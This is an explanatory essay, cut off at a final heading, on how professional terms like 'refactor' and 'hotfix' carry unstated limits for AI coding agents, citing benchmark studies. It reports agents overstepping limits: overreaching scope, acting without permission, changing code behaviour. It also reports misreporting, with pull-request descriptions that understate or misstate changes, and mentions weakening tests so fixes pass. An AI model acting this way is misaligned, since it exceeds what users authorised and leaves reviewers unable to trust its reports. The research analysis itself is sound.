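# Professional terms of art as implicit specifications for AI agents

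## What a professional term asks for beyond its plain meaning

In the instruction "refactor the billing module", "refactor" is a term of art, a word with a settled technical meaning within a trade or profession. Software, accounting, law and medicine all have such words. People who share a training use them to give short instructions that imply many expectations, including what to leave alone. AI agents, which are language models that can edit files and run commands, now receive the same instructions and may or may not meet the same expectations.

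An experienced engineer who gets this instruction will reorganise the code that works out charges and issues invoices, so that the next person finds it easier to read and cheaper to modify. The engineer will probably go in small steps and run the tests after each one. The engineer will also take the instruction to forbid a good deal:

- Customers must owe the same amounts as before, down to the rounding.
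- Other parts of the system that call the billing module must keep working without edits of their own.
- No new features go in, however easy the tidier code makes them.
- A bug that turns up on the way goes into a report or a separate change.
- The neighbouring tax and shipping code stays as it is.

The four-word instruction includes none of this. The central items on the list come from the programmer Martin Fowler's definition in a 1999 book on refactoring. Fowler repeats it in *Definition Of Refactoring* (2004), describing a change that makes software easier to understand and modify "without changing its observable behavior". On the book's website, he adds that refactoring "isn't another word for cleaning up code". Other items, such as leaving the tax code alone, come from professional custom, and engineers would disagree about them more.

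Each item on the list is an implied constraint, an unstated limit that the term places by convention on how to do a task. The limit becomes an explicit constraint if the instruction states it. An instruction's scope is the changes and actions it authorises, explicitly or by implication. Overreach means going outside that scope while carrying out a legitimate task.

Many unstated limits don't come from terms of art. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested agents on requests such as deleting old documents to free up space, where the user obviously wants to keep active projects and files that have no backup. An agent can discover those limits only by exploring its environment. The best of 16 models met every requirement in 48.3% of 205 scenarios, a figure that is low partly because the benchmark kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed. Limits implied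 by a term of art should be easier to handle, because an agent that knows the term knows them before opening any files.

### Why a word can carry limits that nobody states

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) uses a dropped phone call to explain coordination problems. Each person would like the other to call back and pay for the call, but would rather pay than not talk, and if both dial at once they both get a busy signal. Whoever waits while the other dials gets a payoff of 2, the one who dials gets 1, and both get nothing if they do the same thing. A shared habit, such as the original caller ringing back, solves the problem.

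The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of convention on such cases in 1969. He counts a regularity in a group's behaviour as a convention when everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, has roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes, and wants general conformity so long as nearly all the others conform. A different regularity must also have been able to do the same job, and all of this must be common knowledge in the group. Lepore and Stone, in *David Lewis on Convention*, note that Lewis particularly wanted the theory to explain how people know what words mean. "Refactor" fits it fairly well. Engineers could have used the word for any rewrite that leaves code better, and found another word for the careful kind. They need the person who gives the order and the person who carries it out to use the word the same way.

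In "Principles in Refactoring", a chapter in the second edition of *Refactoring*, Fowler concedes that practitioners often use the word very loosely. Lewis's strict definition of a convention requires near-complete conformity, so by that definition there might be no convention of using "refactoring" in its strict sense. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objected to this requirement. She argued that a social circle can have a convention of sending thank-you notes after a dinner party even when few people still send them, because members still think they ought to. Gilbert's view seems to fit professional words better, since a reviewer can tell a colleague "that wasn't a refactoring" and expect the colleague to accept the correction.

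Hilary Putnam's "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975) explains how a speaker can be committed to a word's limits without being able to state them. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but still meant elms when he said "elm". Most people who wear gold rings can't test for gold and rely on the few who can. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labor. Similarly, a finance director who asks for a refactoring of the billing module is asking for what engineers mean by the word, even if the director can't name any of the five limits above. The analogy is imperfect because a metallurgist can settle whether a ring is gold by examining the metal, but only engineers' practice settles what counts as a refactoring, so there is nothing further to consult when engineers disagree.

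Paul Grice studied what listeners can infer from a speaker's choice of words. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005), a driver mentions being low on gas and a companion replies that there is a station around the corner. The driver infers that the station is open, because the reply would otherwise be useless. Grice traced such inferences to a principle of cooperation and a set of maxims under it. Under the maxim of Quantity, speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more. This explains the silence about rounding and invoices, because, as *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test of AI advice to people in constrained circumstances, puts it, people rarely state what they expect the listener to know already. The silence is also informative, since a developer who wanted new rounding rules could have asked for them.

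On Grice's account, a speaker can cancel an inference of this sort without contradiction, which gives a way to test for one. The companion could add "but I don't know whether it's open". Similarly, "Refactor the billing module, and touch the tax code if you need to" makes sense as an instruction, so the limit to one module was only an inference. But "Refactor the billing module so that it charges customers differently" sounds like a misuse of the word to anyone who follows Fowler's definition. Some implied constraints are therefore part of the term's meaning. A reasonable listener infers the others, and those probably give way more easily.

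Putnam's and Grice's accounts differ when speakers use a professional term without the training behind it. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri et al., 2026) describes a fast-growing population of "vibe coders", who direct an agent in ordinary language without reading its changes closely and have no clear sense of where refactoring ends. If one of them types "refactor" and means "make it better", Putnam's account still gives the word its expert meaning. A Gricean listener who knew the speaker would infer less from the choice of word. An agent usually cannot tell who is typing. The narrow, expert meaning is probably the better guess, because a user who wanted more can ask for it in the next message.

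### What an agent does with the instruction

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when a harness, the software around the model, gives it tools and controls which actions need permission. If the instruction is "refactor the billing module", the harness sends it to the model with a description of the tools and perhaps a file of project rules. The model outputs a request to open a file, and the harness opens it and returns the contents. The model proposes an edit and then a test run, and this loop continues until the model signals that the work is finished. On many teams, the result becomes a pull request, a set of proposed code changes that someone reviews before they join the main code. Review can catch overreach in the changed lines but will not catch a deleted database row or an email to a customer, because neither appears in those lines.

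Whether an agent keeps to a term's limits therefore depends on more than the model. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in each of four harnesses on tasks with ambiguous or missing information. Switching from one harness to another raised a DeepSeek model's average success rate by 8.6 percentage points and lowered a GPT model's by 8.1.

Engineers have always built on libraries they have not read, guessing how the code behaves from a short description and a few function signatures. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* describes the present situation as the same problem inverted, because the machine now guesses what the engineer wants.

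### The permitted set

Let s be the state of the code, the data and anything else the agent can reach before the work starts. Let P(v, f, s) be the set of end states that a verb v permits when used in a field f on the starting state s, and let G be the set of end states that meet the stated goal. A run, one attempt at the task, takes s to some end state s′. It completes the task if s′ is in G, and it succeeds only if s′ is in both G and P(v, f, s).

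The field matters because the same verb can permit different things in different trades. "Amend," for example, means different things to a legislative drafter and a programmer using version control. The starting state matters because many limits refer back to it. If the old billing code rounds every invoice down, every permitted end state must do the same, even if the engineer thinks that rule is wrong.

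An agent might open customers' card records during a refactoring and still leave the code exactly as it should be. The final code wouldn't show this, so s′ has to include a log of what the agent did along the way. Huang and colleagues score their tasks similarly. In one task, the agent has to set directory permissions, and a run that reads a forbidden credential source fails on compliance even when the final permissions are correct.

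Runs in G but outside P are common. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) had 14 models act as patient advocates in 47 simulated cases, arranging things such as a new walker or a records transfer. Of the 921 runs that reached every required outcome, 254 (28%) broke a procedural rule, most often by acting without a necessary permission.

AM-Bench compared agents' performance with and without stated constraints. With everything specified, agents completed 77.0% of runs and respected the constraints in 98.7%. With the constraints unstated, completion was 77.5% but compliance fell to 4.7%, and no run achieved both. Completion rates alone would not have revealed the problem. The missing constraints were particular to each task, such as which user profile the agent could open, and the environments contained tools that made the wrong choice tempting. In many cases, no remaining word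 in the instruction pointed to the limit. The result therefore shows how little agents supply when an instruction omits a limit altogether, which is different from using a term of art, where the word that implies the limit is still present.

### Four kinds of implied constraint

The limits that professional words carry fall into four rough kinds.

| Kind of constraint | Term | A result that meets the goal and breaks the constraint |
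| --- | --- | --- |
| Preserve something | Refactor | Clearer billing code that charges some customers a cent more |
| Change as little as possible | Hotfix (an urgent repair to software in use) | The fault is gone, and so are three old functions nearby |
| Change nothing | Code freeze (a period when no changes go in) | A correct and well-tested improvement, merged during the freeze |
| Keep a record or stay independent | Audit | Accounts that balance because the auditor corrected them |

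These terms define P differently. For "refactor", P contains every end state that behaves the same as s, which leaves a lot of room for rearrangement. For "hotfix", P contains the members of G that are close to s, where "close" is a matter of judgement. For "freeze", P contains only s. If someone asks for an edit to frozen code, G and P share no members, and the right response is to stop and say so, which may be hard for an agent built to finish tasks. The limits on an audit concern the log more than the end state, since two identical sets of accounts can differ in who corrected them and whether the corrections were recorded. Real terms combine these kinds of limits. A hotfix, for example, has to preserve whatever already worked, and in most companies it also leaves a record.

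### Three ways to fail

Suppose an agent refactors the billing module and the invoices change, even though refactoring is supposed to preserve behaviour. The model may treat "refactor" as a synonym for "improve" and give the wrong answer when asked what the term requires. It may answer correctly but still change the rounding because another rule looks better. Or it may try to preserve the behaviour and make a mistake. The invoices look the same in all three cases, but a written explanation of the term would fix only the first.

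For a word as widely documented as "refactor", ignorance is probably the least common cause. There is strong evidence that models break rules they have been given. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer had to correct or push back against the agent. The agent had violated an explicit constraint in 38.33% of these episodes and overreached in 10.20%. This comparison can't show that agents follow implied constraints more reliably, because the logs contain only what developers noticed and complained about, and people more readily notice a breach of a rule they wrote themselves.

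*ContextCov* (2026), which studies the instruction files that software projects keep for agents, separates two routes to this failure. In omission, the model does not attend to the rule while it writes, and in override, it puts common coding patterns or quick completion ahead of the rule. *STOCKTAKE* (2026), which studies simulated business decisions, uses the term "knowing-doing gap" for the wider pattern in which a model states the right diagnosis and then acts against it. In one patient-advocacy run, an agent asked a patient for permission to deal with one doctor's office, got it, and then cited that consent when it booked an appointment at a wheelchair clinic. The agent evidently had some grasp of the rule, since it asked for consent. Reading the guide to consent may have helped agents follow the permission rules, but not by much. They broke a permission rule in 29% of the runs in which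 they had read the guide and in 39% of the runs in which they had not.

Agents can also fail because they lack skill. *Refactoring Runaway* (2026) describes agents that add a parameter to a method without accounting for the other classes that inherit it, which breaks code they did not intend to change. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) reports that putting a decision rule into the prompt did not reliably improve adherence to it in any of three models. For one of them, Claude Haiku, the difficulty was in applying the rule.

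Vasudevan and colleagues also gave two models a verified safe route through each case. The share of runs that reached the outcomes without breaking a rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for one model and from 44.0% to 97.2% for the other. They conclude that the main problem is finding a route, which would make it largely a matter of skill. This is plausible, but a verified route also shows the agent which permissions it needs and when, so it would help just as much if the problem were ignorance. Session logs don't settle the question either, because Tang and colleagues could not determine a cause in 26.85% of their episodes. Asking the model beforehand what the term requires would at least separate ignorance from the other two explanations.

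## Refactor: changing the structure of code without changing what it does

The strict sense of "refactor" goes back to William Opdyke's 1992 doctoral thesis at the University of Illinois, which treated refactorings as restructurings that preserve a program's behaviour, meaning that it should give the same outputs for the same inputs before and after the change. Nobody can try every input, so Opdyke gave each kind of refactoring preconditions that a tool could check by inspecting the code. For example, a tool that moves part of a class into a new class must first make sure that no other class already has the new name. Fowler's later definition keeps the requirement to preserve behaviour and adds a purpose, to make the code easier to work with.

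Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* that refactoring needs a structural aim as well as preserved behaviour. An agent that returns the file unchanged has preserved its behaviour but has not refactored it.

The limit itself has a compact formal statement. Write C for the old code, C′ for the new code and I for the set of inputs that the code has to handle. The new code preserves behaviour if

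C(i) = C′(i) for every i in I.

The permitted set P for "refactor" contains the versions that meet this condition, and the goal set G contains the better-organised ones.

Someone has to decide which inputs belong in I. If a function calculates parcel postage, it probably doesn't matter whether the old and new versions agree about a parcel with negative weight. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, needed such limits before testing. They took the limits from earlier work in which GPT-4 proposed the legal types and combinations of arguments and people checked the proposals.

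Even when I is settled, no procedure can decide the condition for every pair of programs, which follows from Alan Turing's work on the halting problem. In practice, engineers test a sample of inputs. If the two versions disagree on one legal input in a thousand, the chance that n randomly drawn inputs all miss the difference is 0.999 to the power n. Eight tests will miss it about 99% of the time, and 2,000 tests will still miss it about 14% of the time. Although one disagreement proves that the versions differ, tests can prove that they match only by covering every input.

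### What counts as behaviour

Callers can notice more than a program's output. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (Gheyi, Melo and colleagues, 2026) defines behavior from the point of view of client code, meaning other code that uses the program through its public methods. Unchanged client code must get the same return values, printed output, errors and visible changes of state from both versions. If the new version no longer compiles, that also counts as a change.

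Refactoring can easily introduce errors. In one example, a Java method prints the first item of a list if a flag is on and prints "ok" otherwise. The flag is off and the list is empty, so the program prints "ok". The programming tool IntelliJ IDEA moved this conditional into a new method and passed the first item as an argument. Java evaluates arguments before calling a method, so the program now tries to get the first item of an empty list and crashes. Even experienced developers of the tool did not understand the problem from the initial bug report.

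It is harder to say whether timing and logs count as behaviour. Oliveira, Ribeiro and Gheyi (2026), in *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models*, count timing and synchronisation as observable and tell their model to treat added logging as a possible behavioural change. Gheyi and colleagues' list includes neither timing nor logging. In "Principles in Refactoring", Fowler allows performance to change a little as long as nothing changes that the user should care about. That seems right for most code, but it makes what counts as a refactor depend on who the users are. A new log message is harmless unless it breaks someone's monitoring system. Hyrum's law, a rule of thumb from Google engineer Hyrum Wright, is that once an interface has enough users, each of its behaviours will have someone who depends on it, regardless of its documentation.

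Existing bugs also count as behaviour in this sense. Here is a small function that reads the comma-separated discount codes a customer typed into an order form.

```python
def discount_codes(field):
    codes = []
    for part in field.split(","):
        codes.append(part.strip())
    return codes
```

An agent that wants to tidy it might write this.

```python
def discount_codes(field):
    return [p.strip() for p in field.split(",") if p.strip()]
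```

The second version is shorter, and most reviewers would like it better. It also drops blank codes, which the first version kept.

| What the customer typed | Old result | New result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SPRING, VIP | "SPRING" and "VIP" | "SPRING" and "VIP" |
| SPRING, (with a stray comma) | "SPRING" and a blank code | "SPRING" |
| nothing | one blank code | an empty list |

Removing blank discount codes can break other code, even though a blank code is surely a bug. Suppose the checkout page looks up the rate of the first code on the list, and years ago someone made this work by giving the blank code a rate of zero. Once the tidied code drops blanks, a customer who types nothing produces an empty list, and the order fails when the checkout page tries to read the first item. A test that uses real codes passes on both versions. The faithful refactoring is the one-line version without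 its final condition, and the blank codes go into a bug report.

Fowler writes in his chapter that any bug he notices while refactoring should still be there afterwards, although he allows himself to fix latent bugs that nobody else has noticed yet. An agent can seldom use that exception because it rarely knows whether anyone else has noticed a bug.

The example also depends on where the system's boundary lies. If the agent can see and edit the checkout page, it could change the page and the function together and leave the customer's experience as it was. It can't do that if other companies call the function. Formal checks have to set a boundary too. Gheyi and colleagues compare only the public methods that exist in both versions, so renaming a public method passes their check even though it would break any outside program that still used the old name.

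### How developers use the word

For *A Field Study of Refactoring Challenges and Benefits* (2012), Kim, Zimmermann and Nagappan sent a survey to 1,290 engineers at Microsoft who had used some form of the word "refactor" in their notes on code changes during the previous two years, and 328 replied. When asked "how do you define refactoring?", 46% of developers did not mention preserving behaviour, semantics or functionality. 78% mentioned improving something, such as readability, maintainability or performance. One wrote "Rewriting code to make it better in some way."

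The figure is easy to confuse with two others, because the paper gives 46% three times. It is also the share who said that the refactorings they do by hand differ from those their tools offer, and the share who refactor while fixing bugs or adding features. (That last habit becomes overreach when the instruction was only to fix the bug.)

Engineers can leave behaviour preservation out of a quick definition without rejecting it. In the same survey, 77% named subtle bugs and regressions as a risk of refactoring, and a regression is a loss of behaviour that used to work. If both percentages cover the same respondents, at least 23% left preservation out of their definition but still worried about losing it. Another engineer wrote that, strictly speaking, refactoring doesn't change behaviour, but that realistically people refactor while adding features or fixing bugs.

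Still, this weakens the claim that "refactor" has one settled meaning. The respondents had all used the word at work, so they were probably more expert than many people who now type it to an agent. The word doesn't seem to follow a convention in Lewis's sense, in which nearly everyone conforms and expects the others to. It might follow one in Gilbert's sense, since the engineer who wrote "strictly speaking" knew the rule and knew that colleagues broke it. Researchers disagree as well. Kim and colleagues cite Ralph Johnson, who supervised Opdyke's thesis, for the view that refactoring preserves behaviour in some respects but not necessarily in all. Most of the literature shares a strict definition, but usage in the trade is much looser.

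Language models learn from textbooks that give Fowler's definition and from public code in which developers have written "refactor" above a change that also fixes a bug. Such mixtures are common enough that Xu, Yang and Chen (2026), in *SWE-Refactor*, had to filter the histories of 18 Java projects to find refactorings with nothing else in them. A model could therefore recite the definition correctly and still have picked up the habit of mixing other changes into a refactor.

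### How often models change behaviour when they restructure code

Dristi and Dwyer measured how well models meet the formal condition. They took 364 short Python programs and functions from three standard collections of programming problems and had six models rewrite each one twice, once to make it faster and once to make it simpler, for a total of 4,368 rewrites. They then used differential fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer generates many varied inputs, runs the original and the rewrite on each, and compares the results. They tested each rewrite on 1,000 or 2,000 inputs and counted any mismatch as a failure.

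Of the 3,538 rewrites that compiled and didn't time out, 933 (26%) behaved differently from the original. The rate ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral, a 22-billion-parameter open model. The true rate of broken rewrites is probably higher, because the 830 excluded rewrites include some that didn't compile, which Gheyi and colleagues would count as failures. Simplifying code was no safer than speeding it up, with about 26% of rewrites changing behavior in each case.

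The existing tests passed 202 of the 933 faulty rewrites, or 21.65%. More tests didn't obviously help. A collection with about 21 tests per problem missed 22.41% of the faulty rewrites, and one with three tests per problem missed 21.65%. Dristi and Dwyer suspect that many of the extra tests exercise the same paths through the code. The problems also differ in difficulty, which makes the comparison less reliable.

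These numbers provide little evidence about whether models respect the word "refactor", because the prompts didn't use it. One prompt began "Optimize" and the other "Simplify". Neither said that the results had to stay the same, though both told the model to return the original if it could not make the change "safely". A model that understood this and still changed the results most likely made a mistake. So the study mainly measures skill, and the models it tested are now old (GPT-4o dates from 2024).

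Newer models do better on small refactoring jobs but still struggle with large ones. Xu and colleagues collected 1,099 refactorings that developers had carried out, of which 922 were single steps, such as moving a method to another class, and 177 combined two steps. A model received the method and the name of the refactoring to perform. It succeeded if its code compiled and passed the project's tests, and an automatic detector found the requested refactoring with no other change in function.

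OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.1-Codex, succeeded on 39.4% of the combined refactorings. Thillen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) report in *CODETASTE* that it scored 75% on the whole benchmark. If both figures come from comparable runs, it succeeded on about 82% of the single steps. An agent would fail by changing the code's behaviour, but also by reorganising the code harmlessly in a different way from the one requested.

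Thillen and colleagues built a much harder test from 100 large refactorings in real projects. On average, each refactoring touched 92 files and about 2,600 lines. In the main version, the agent gets a detailed description of the change, nearly 2,000 characters long. The researchers then run the project's tests and use pattern-matching rules to check that the old code patterns are gone and the new ones are in place. The combined score counts the pattern checks only when the tests still pass.

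| Model | Requested patterns in place | Runs with no major test regression | Combined score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.0% | 76.0% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 70.4% | 47.0% | 34.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.0% | 43.0% | 32.1% |

All three did most of what the description asked, but they differed more in how much they broke while doing it. Thillen and colleagues looked at individual cases and found that GPT-5.2 made targeted edits, while Sonnet 4.5 ran search-and-replace commands across the whole project. GPT-5.2 ran the tests less often than Sonnet, so its advantage doesn't come from more checking. Some of its failures may be unfinished work, since 14 of its runs hit the spending limit of $11 per task.

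On the same benchmark, Thillen and colleagues calculated what share of each agent's changed lines matched the rules for the requested refactoring. The three models scored between 48.4% and 50.2%, and the original human developers scored 48.5%. This suggests that agents with a full description stray from the requested refactoring about as much as people do. The rules don't cover every legitimate line, so the unmatched lines aren't necessarily unrelated to the refactoring.

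When the agents were given only a vague area to improve, described in 38 characters on average, the best combined score fell to 7.9%. They mostly kept the tests passing but chose different improvements from the developers'. Sometimes they focused on something conspicuous, such as a typo in a class name, and ignored the wider problem. A different choice can still be a good refactoring, so the low score isn't a count of errors. It shows that "refactor", which limits P quite tightly, leaves G almost open. The person who gives the instruction has to supply the goal.

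*REFINE* (Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson, 2026) tested the most recent models in these studies, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. Each model was given the same 450 Java files and asked to reduce "code smells", which are patterns that a checking tool flags as signs of poor structure. The models worked inside a multi-step process that planned the changes and checked the results. Static checks, which read the code without running it, looked for things that a careless refactoring tends to lose, such as public methods and error handling. Opus 4.8 passed the overall preservation check on 90.0% of files, GPT-5.5 on 88.0% and Gemini on 81.8%. Nobody compiled the new code or ran any tests in the main experiment, so a pass means only that the features the checks looked for were still present.

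One result looks more like a quirk of measurement than a fact about the models. Calls to "assert" or "fail", which stop a program when something has gone wrong, survived in exactly 257 of 450 files for each of the three models. An exact tie seems unlikely because the models edited so differently, with Gemini deleting a lot and Opus splitting methods into smaller ones. When Waseem and colleagues prompted the same models directly on a subset of 150 files, without the multi-step process, these calls survived every time. The overall check must also leave this item out, since more files pass the overall check than pass this item.

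The figures on public methods are more useful. The direct prompt told the models to preserve public interfaces, but 24.9% of the outputs had at least one public method signature missing or altered. The multi-step process cut this to 8.0%. Many of the missing methods may have been renamed, because Waseem and colleagues' totals for renamed and removed methods are close for each model, but code that calls the old name would fail either way. The mistake is easier to understand given that the models saw one file at a time and could not look up which code called it. Still, an agent that breaks an explicit constraint of this kind can hardly be relied on to infer it from the word "refactor".

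These studies show that models often change what code does when they restructure it, and that the better models of early 2026 avoided much of this. None of the studies compares "refactor" with another verb while holding the rest of the instruction fixed, so how much the word itself contributes is still unknown.

### When the description understates the change

A reviewer who opens a pull request labelled as a refactoring expects the program to behave as before, and will probably read the code on that assumption. The label does harm if the change goes further than described.

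Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests from five coding agents. They scored each request on three rough signals, such as whether the description mentions tests when no test file has changed. They found serious mismatches in 1.7% of all requests and 3.5% of refactoring requests (54 of 1,553). On 600 requests labelled by hand, this crude scoring caught 55% of the serious mismatches, and about a quarter of its flags were false positives.

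The researchers then sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched requests by type. Across all kinds of work, the most common fault was a description that claimed changes the agent had not made (45.4%). Among the mismatched refactoring requests, it was a description that understated the scope of the change (40.5%). If the same share holds among the 54 serious cases, that is about 22 requests out of 1,553.

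An agent can understate the scope of a refactoring without changing what the code does, for example by renaming something in forty files and mentioning only three of them. Gong and colleagues did not check whether the unmentioned changes altered the programs' behaviour. Project maintainers did seem to notice that something was wrong, since they accepted 42.6% of the refactoring requests with serious mismatches, compared with 78.1% of the others.

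### Language models as judges of preserved behaviour

If tests miss a fifth of faulty rewrites and descriptions can mislead, another option is to have a language model read both versions and judge whether they behave the same. Testers call any check that answers this kind of question an oracle.

Gheyi and colleagues tested models on 226 faulty refactorings that users had reported in popular Java programming tools. In 185 of them the new code does not compile, so a compiler can catch the error. The other 41 are more interesting because the new code compiles but behaves differently. A model got credit for one of these only if it said that the behaviour had changed and wrote a test that gave different results on the original and refactored code. Gemini 3.1 Pro got credit for 40 of the 41. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-OSS-20B, a model small enough to run on a desktop computer, each got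 credit for 38.

These scores may overstate how well the models judge refactorings. The programs average only about 11 lines, and some of the bug reports have been public since 2005, so the models may have seen them in training. Every case in the set is faulty, so a model that tends to reject refactorings would score well. There is some evidence against this bias in GPT-5.4, which accepted 48 of 50 correct refactorings in a separate set, though with a higher reasoning setting than in the main test.

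GPT-5.4's result was also sensitive to temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers. People who want repeatable results often set it to zero, which makes the model nearly always pick the likeliest next word. At zero, GPT-5.4 caught only 24 of the 41 behaviour changes and declared 15 of the others safe.

On code from a real project, the definition of "observable" mattered at least as much as the model. Oliveira and colleagues used 217 changes that Rope, a Python refactoring tool, had made to a language-processing library. A developer with ten years' experience looked at the changed lines and judged that 64 of the changes altered behaviour. Given the same lines, GPT-5.2 flagged 197 of the changes, including all 64 that the developer had identified.

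Most of GPT-5.2's 133 extra alarms concerned code that might exist elsewhere. In one case, Rope had moved a line into a new method. GPT-5.2 objected that a subclass, a more specialised version of the same class, could replace the new method and so change the output. This is correct, but nothing in the changed lines suggested that such a subclass existed. In other cases, it objected that a new function adds a name that other code could import. By that standard, extracting a function would almost never count as refactoring. The human verdicts may also be wrong in places, since they came from one person who could not see the rest of the project, so some of the 133 alarms may have been justified.

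Oliveira and colleagues used GPT-OSS-20B as the judge and traced the changes it flagged to 13 distinct faults in Rope, whose developers accepted 12 as bugs. The smaller model caught 91% of the changes the expert had marked, and about a third of its flags were false alarms.

A model that reports a change in behaviour can be asked to supply, as Gheyi and colleagues require, a test that anyone can run on both versions. A verdict of "preserved" comes with no such test and means only that the model found no difference. GPT-5.4 gave that verdict for 15 programs of a few lines each whose behaviour had changed.

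## Bug fix and hotfix: repairing one fault and leaving the rest alone

A refactoring should preserve all the behavior users can observe, whereas engineers expect a bug fix to change the faulty behavior and nothing else. If the billing module charges tax twice on refunds, an engineer fixing this should correct the refunds without changing ordinary invoices or renaming the module's confusing variables.

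The formal condition for refactoring needs only a small change to fit. Let B be the set of inputs that the old code C gets wrong. A new version C′ leaves the rest alone if

C′(i) = C(i) for every i in I that is not in B.

It completes the task if it also gives the right result for every input in B. A bug report usually describes only one or two of the failures in B. If a customer in Lyon reports the double tax and customers in Berlin have the same problem, most engineers would fix it for both.

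"Bug fix" also implies a small edit, which is a separate requirement from limiting changes in behaviour. Changing one character in a function used across a company can alter thousands of results, while a sixty-line rewrite may alter none. Engineers still prefer small edits because they are quicker to review and have fewer places for new mistakes. Tests that cover the right inputs can catch unwanted changes in behaviour, but they don't check whether an edit is larger than necessary.

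### What makes a fix hot

*Hot Fixing Software* (Hanna, Clark and colleagues, 2024), a review of 91 articles from 2000 to 2022, sorts definitions of "hotfix" into two main groups. In one, a hotfix is a repair that engineers install while the system keeps running. In the other, it is a small, temporary repair to an urgent fault in software that people are using. The reviewers think the first sense probably came first, with "hot" meaning that the system was live. Engineers would go to that trouble only for something urgent, so the word came to imply urgency.

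Hanna and colleagues propose calling the first kind a "hot patch". They define a hotfix as an "unplanned improvement to a specific time-critical issue" in a production system, meaning one that real users depend on. They deliberately leave "time-critical" open because a fault that affects one important customer may be urgent for one business and trivial for another.

The two senses could lead an agent to act differently. An agent with access to a live server might install an urgent repair and restart the server to load it. That's a good hotfix in the newer sense, but it breaks the main condition of the older one, and customers halfway through an order may lose their baskets. A repair that needs no restart satisfies both senses, so an agent that can't tell which sense the user means should probably look for such a repair, or ask before restarting.

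Suppose a checkout page crashes whenever a customer leaves the discount field blank, and someone tells an engineer to hotfix it. The engineer would usually understand the following:

- Stop the crash now, even if the underlying cause remains.
- Change as little as possible.
- Don't wait for the next scheduled release, and cut back on testing if necessary.
- Leave the permanent repair and any tidying for later.

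People normally expect a fix to be correct under all conditions and not to create extra work later. Calling it a "hotfix" gives permission to relax both expectations in exchange for speed. Here the hotfix might be a two-line check that treats a blank field as no discount. A better design for discount codes can wait until the morning, although it may wait much longer. The review describes a study of emergency updates in the Google Play store, which found that they often became permanent.

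### Urgent fixes by people and by agents

*Hot Fixing in the Wild* (Hanna, Zamorano López and colleagues, 2026) compares urgent repairs with ordinary ones, using pull requests from more than 61,000 GitHub repositories. Some came from people and some from five popular coding agents.

The researchers had three small language models judge whether each issue described an urgent failure in production. They then kept only the issues for which someone opened a pull request within 12 hours and closed it within the next 24. The study therefore covers repairs that looked urgent. Because the researchers did not search for the word "hotfix", it can't show how an agent responds to an instruction that contains the term.

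The choice of model made a large difference. Llama 3.2 flagged 269 issues as urgent and Qwen 2.5 flagged 33. Four of the researchers checked a 20% sample by hand and agreed with all of Qwen's choices and about half of those from each of the other two models. Qwen's sample was only about seven issues, however. One false alarm mentioned "many GitHub users" but concerned a recreational game that nobody had deployed.

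In the Qwen set, urgent fixes changed 3.9 files and added 25.7 lines on average, while ordinary fixes changed 27.7 files and added 90 lines. But the median fix added 5.5 lines if urgent and 4 if ordinary, so the averages differ largely because a few ordinary fixes were very large. The selection method also favours small changes, since a pull request that closes within a day is likely to be short whether or not it is urgent. The evidence that urgency itself makes fixes smaller is therefore fairly weak.

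Agents wrote only a small share of the urgent fixes, and the number depends on the classifier.

| Classifier | Urgent fixes by people | Urgent fixes by agents | People's fixes that touched test files | Agents' fixes that touched test files |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 | 31 | 6 | 29.0% | 33.3% |
| Phi-4-mini | 99 | 13 | 31.3% | 61.5% |
| Llama 3.2 | 229 | 41 | 47.5% | 73.0% |

About 54% of ordinary fixes touched a test file. People seem to skip tests when they are in a hurry, and agents seem to skip them less. But this difference almost disappears in the Qwen set, which the human checkers trusted most. The counts there are two of six agent fixes and nine of 31 human ones, which are far too few to settle the question. The human group isn't purely human either, since "Copilot", the name of GitHub's AI assistant, was among the most common words in people's descriptions of their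 urgent fixes.

Hanna and colleagues suggest that agents may be updating tests out of general habit, without recognising the emergency, and that these updates could be risky if they delay a repair. The habit does seem general. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) studied 18 recent models on benchmark tasks with no emergency, and 81.5% of the successful patches (sets of code changes) on its main benchmark edited a test file.

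Whether this breaks the convention depends on whether "hotfix" means that new tests are forbidden or just optional. The second reading seems more natural. Tests don't normally run in the live system, so a new one can't make the outage worse. Someone does have to spend time reading it and waiting for it to run, but an agent could avoid most of that delay by sending the repair first and the test in a second pull request.

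The tests that agents add are often worth having. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small artificial bugs in code that agents had repaired. These tests caught 68.1% of the bugs, while the existing tests in the same files caught 45.6%. But agents wrote most of their tests after the fix, and rarely showed a test failing on the old code and passing on the new. Without that check, nobody knows whether the test would have caught the original bug.

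No version of the convention allows weakening an existing test so that a bad fix passes. *Hot Fixing in the Wild* detected test changes from file names, so such an edit would count in the table the same as a useful new test.

### Measuring the edit against a known repair

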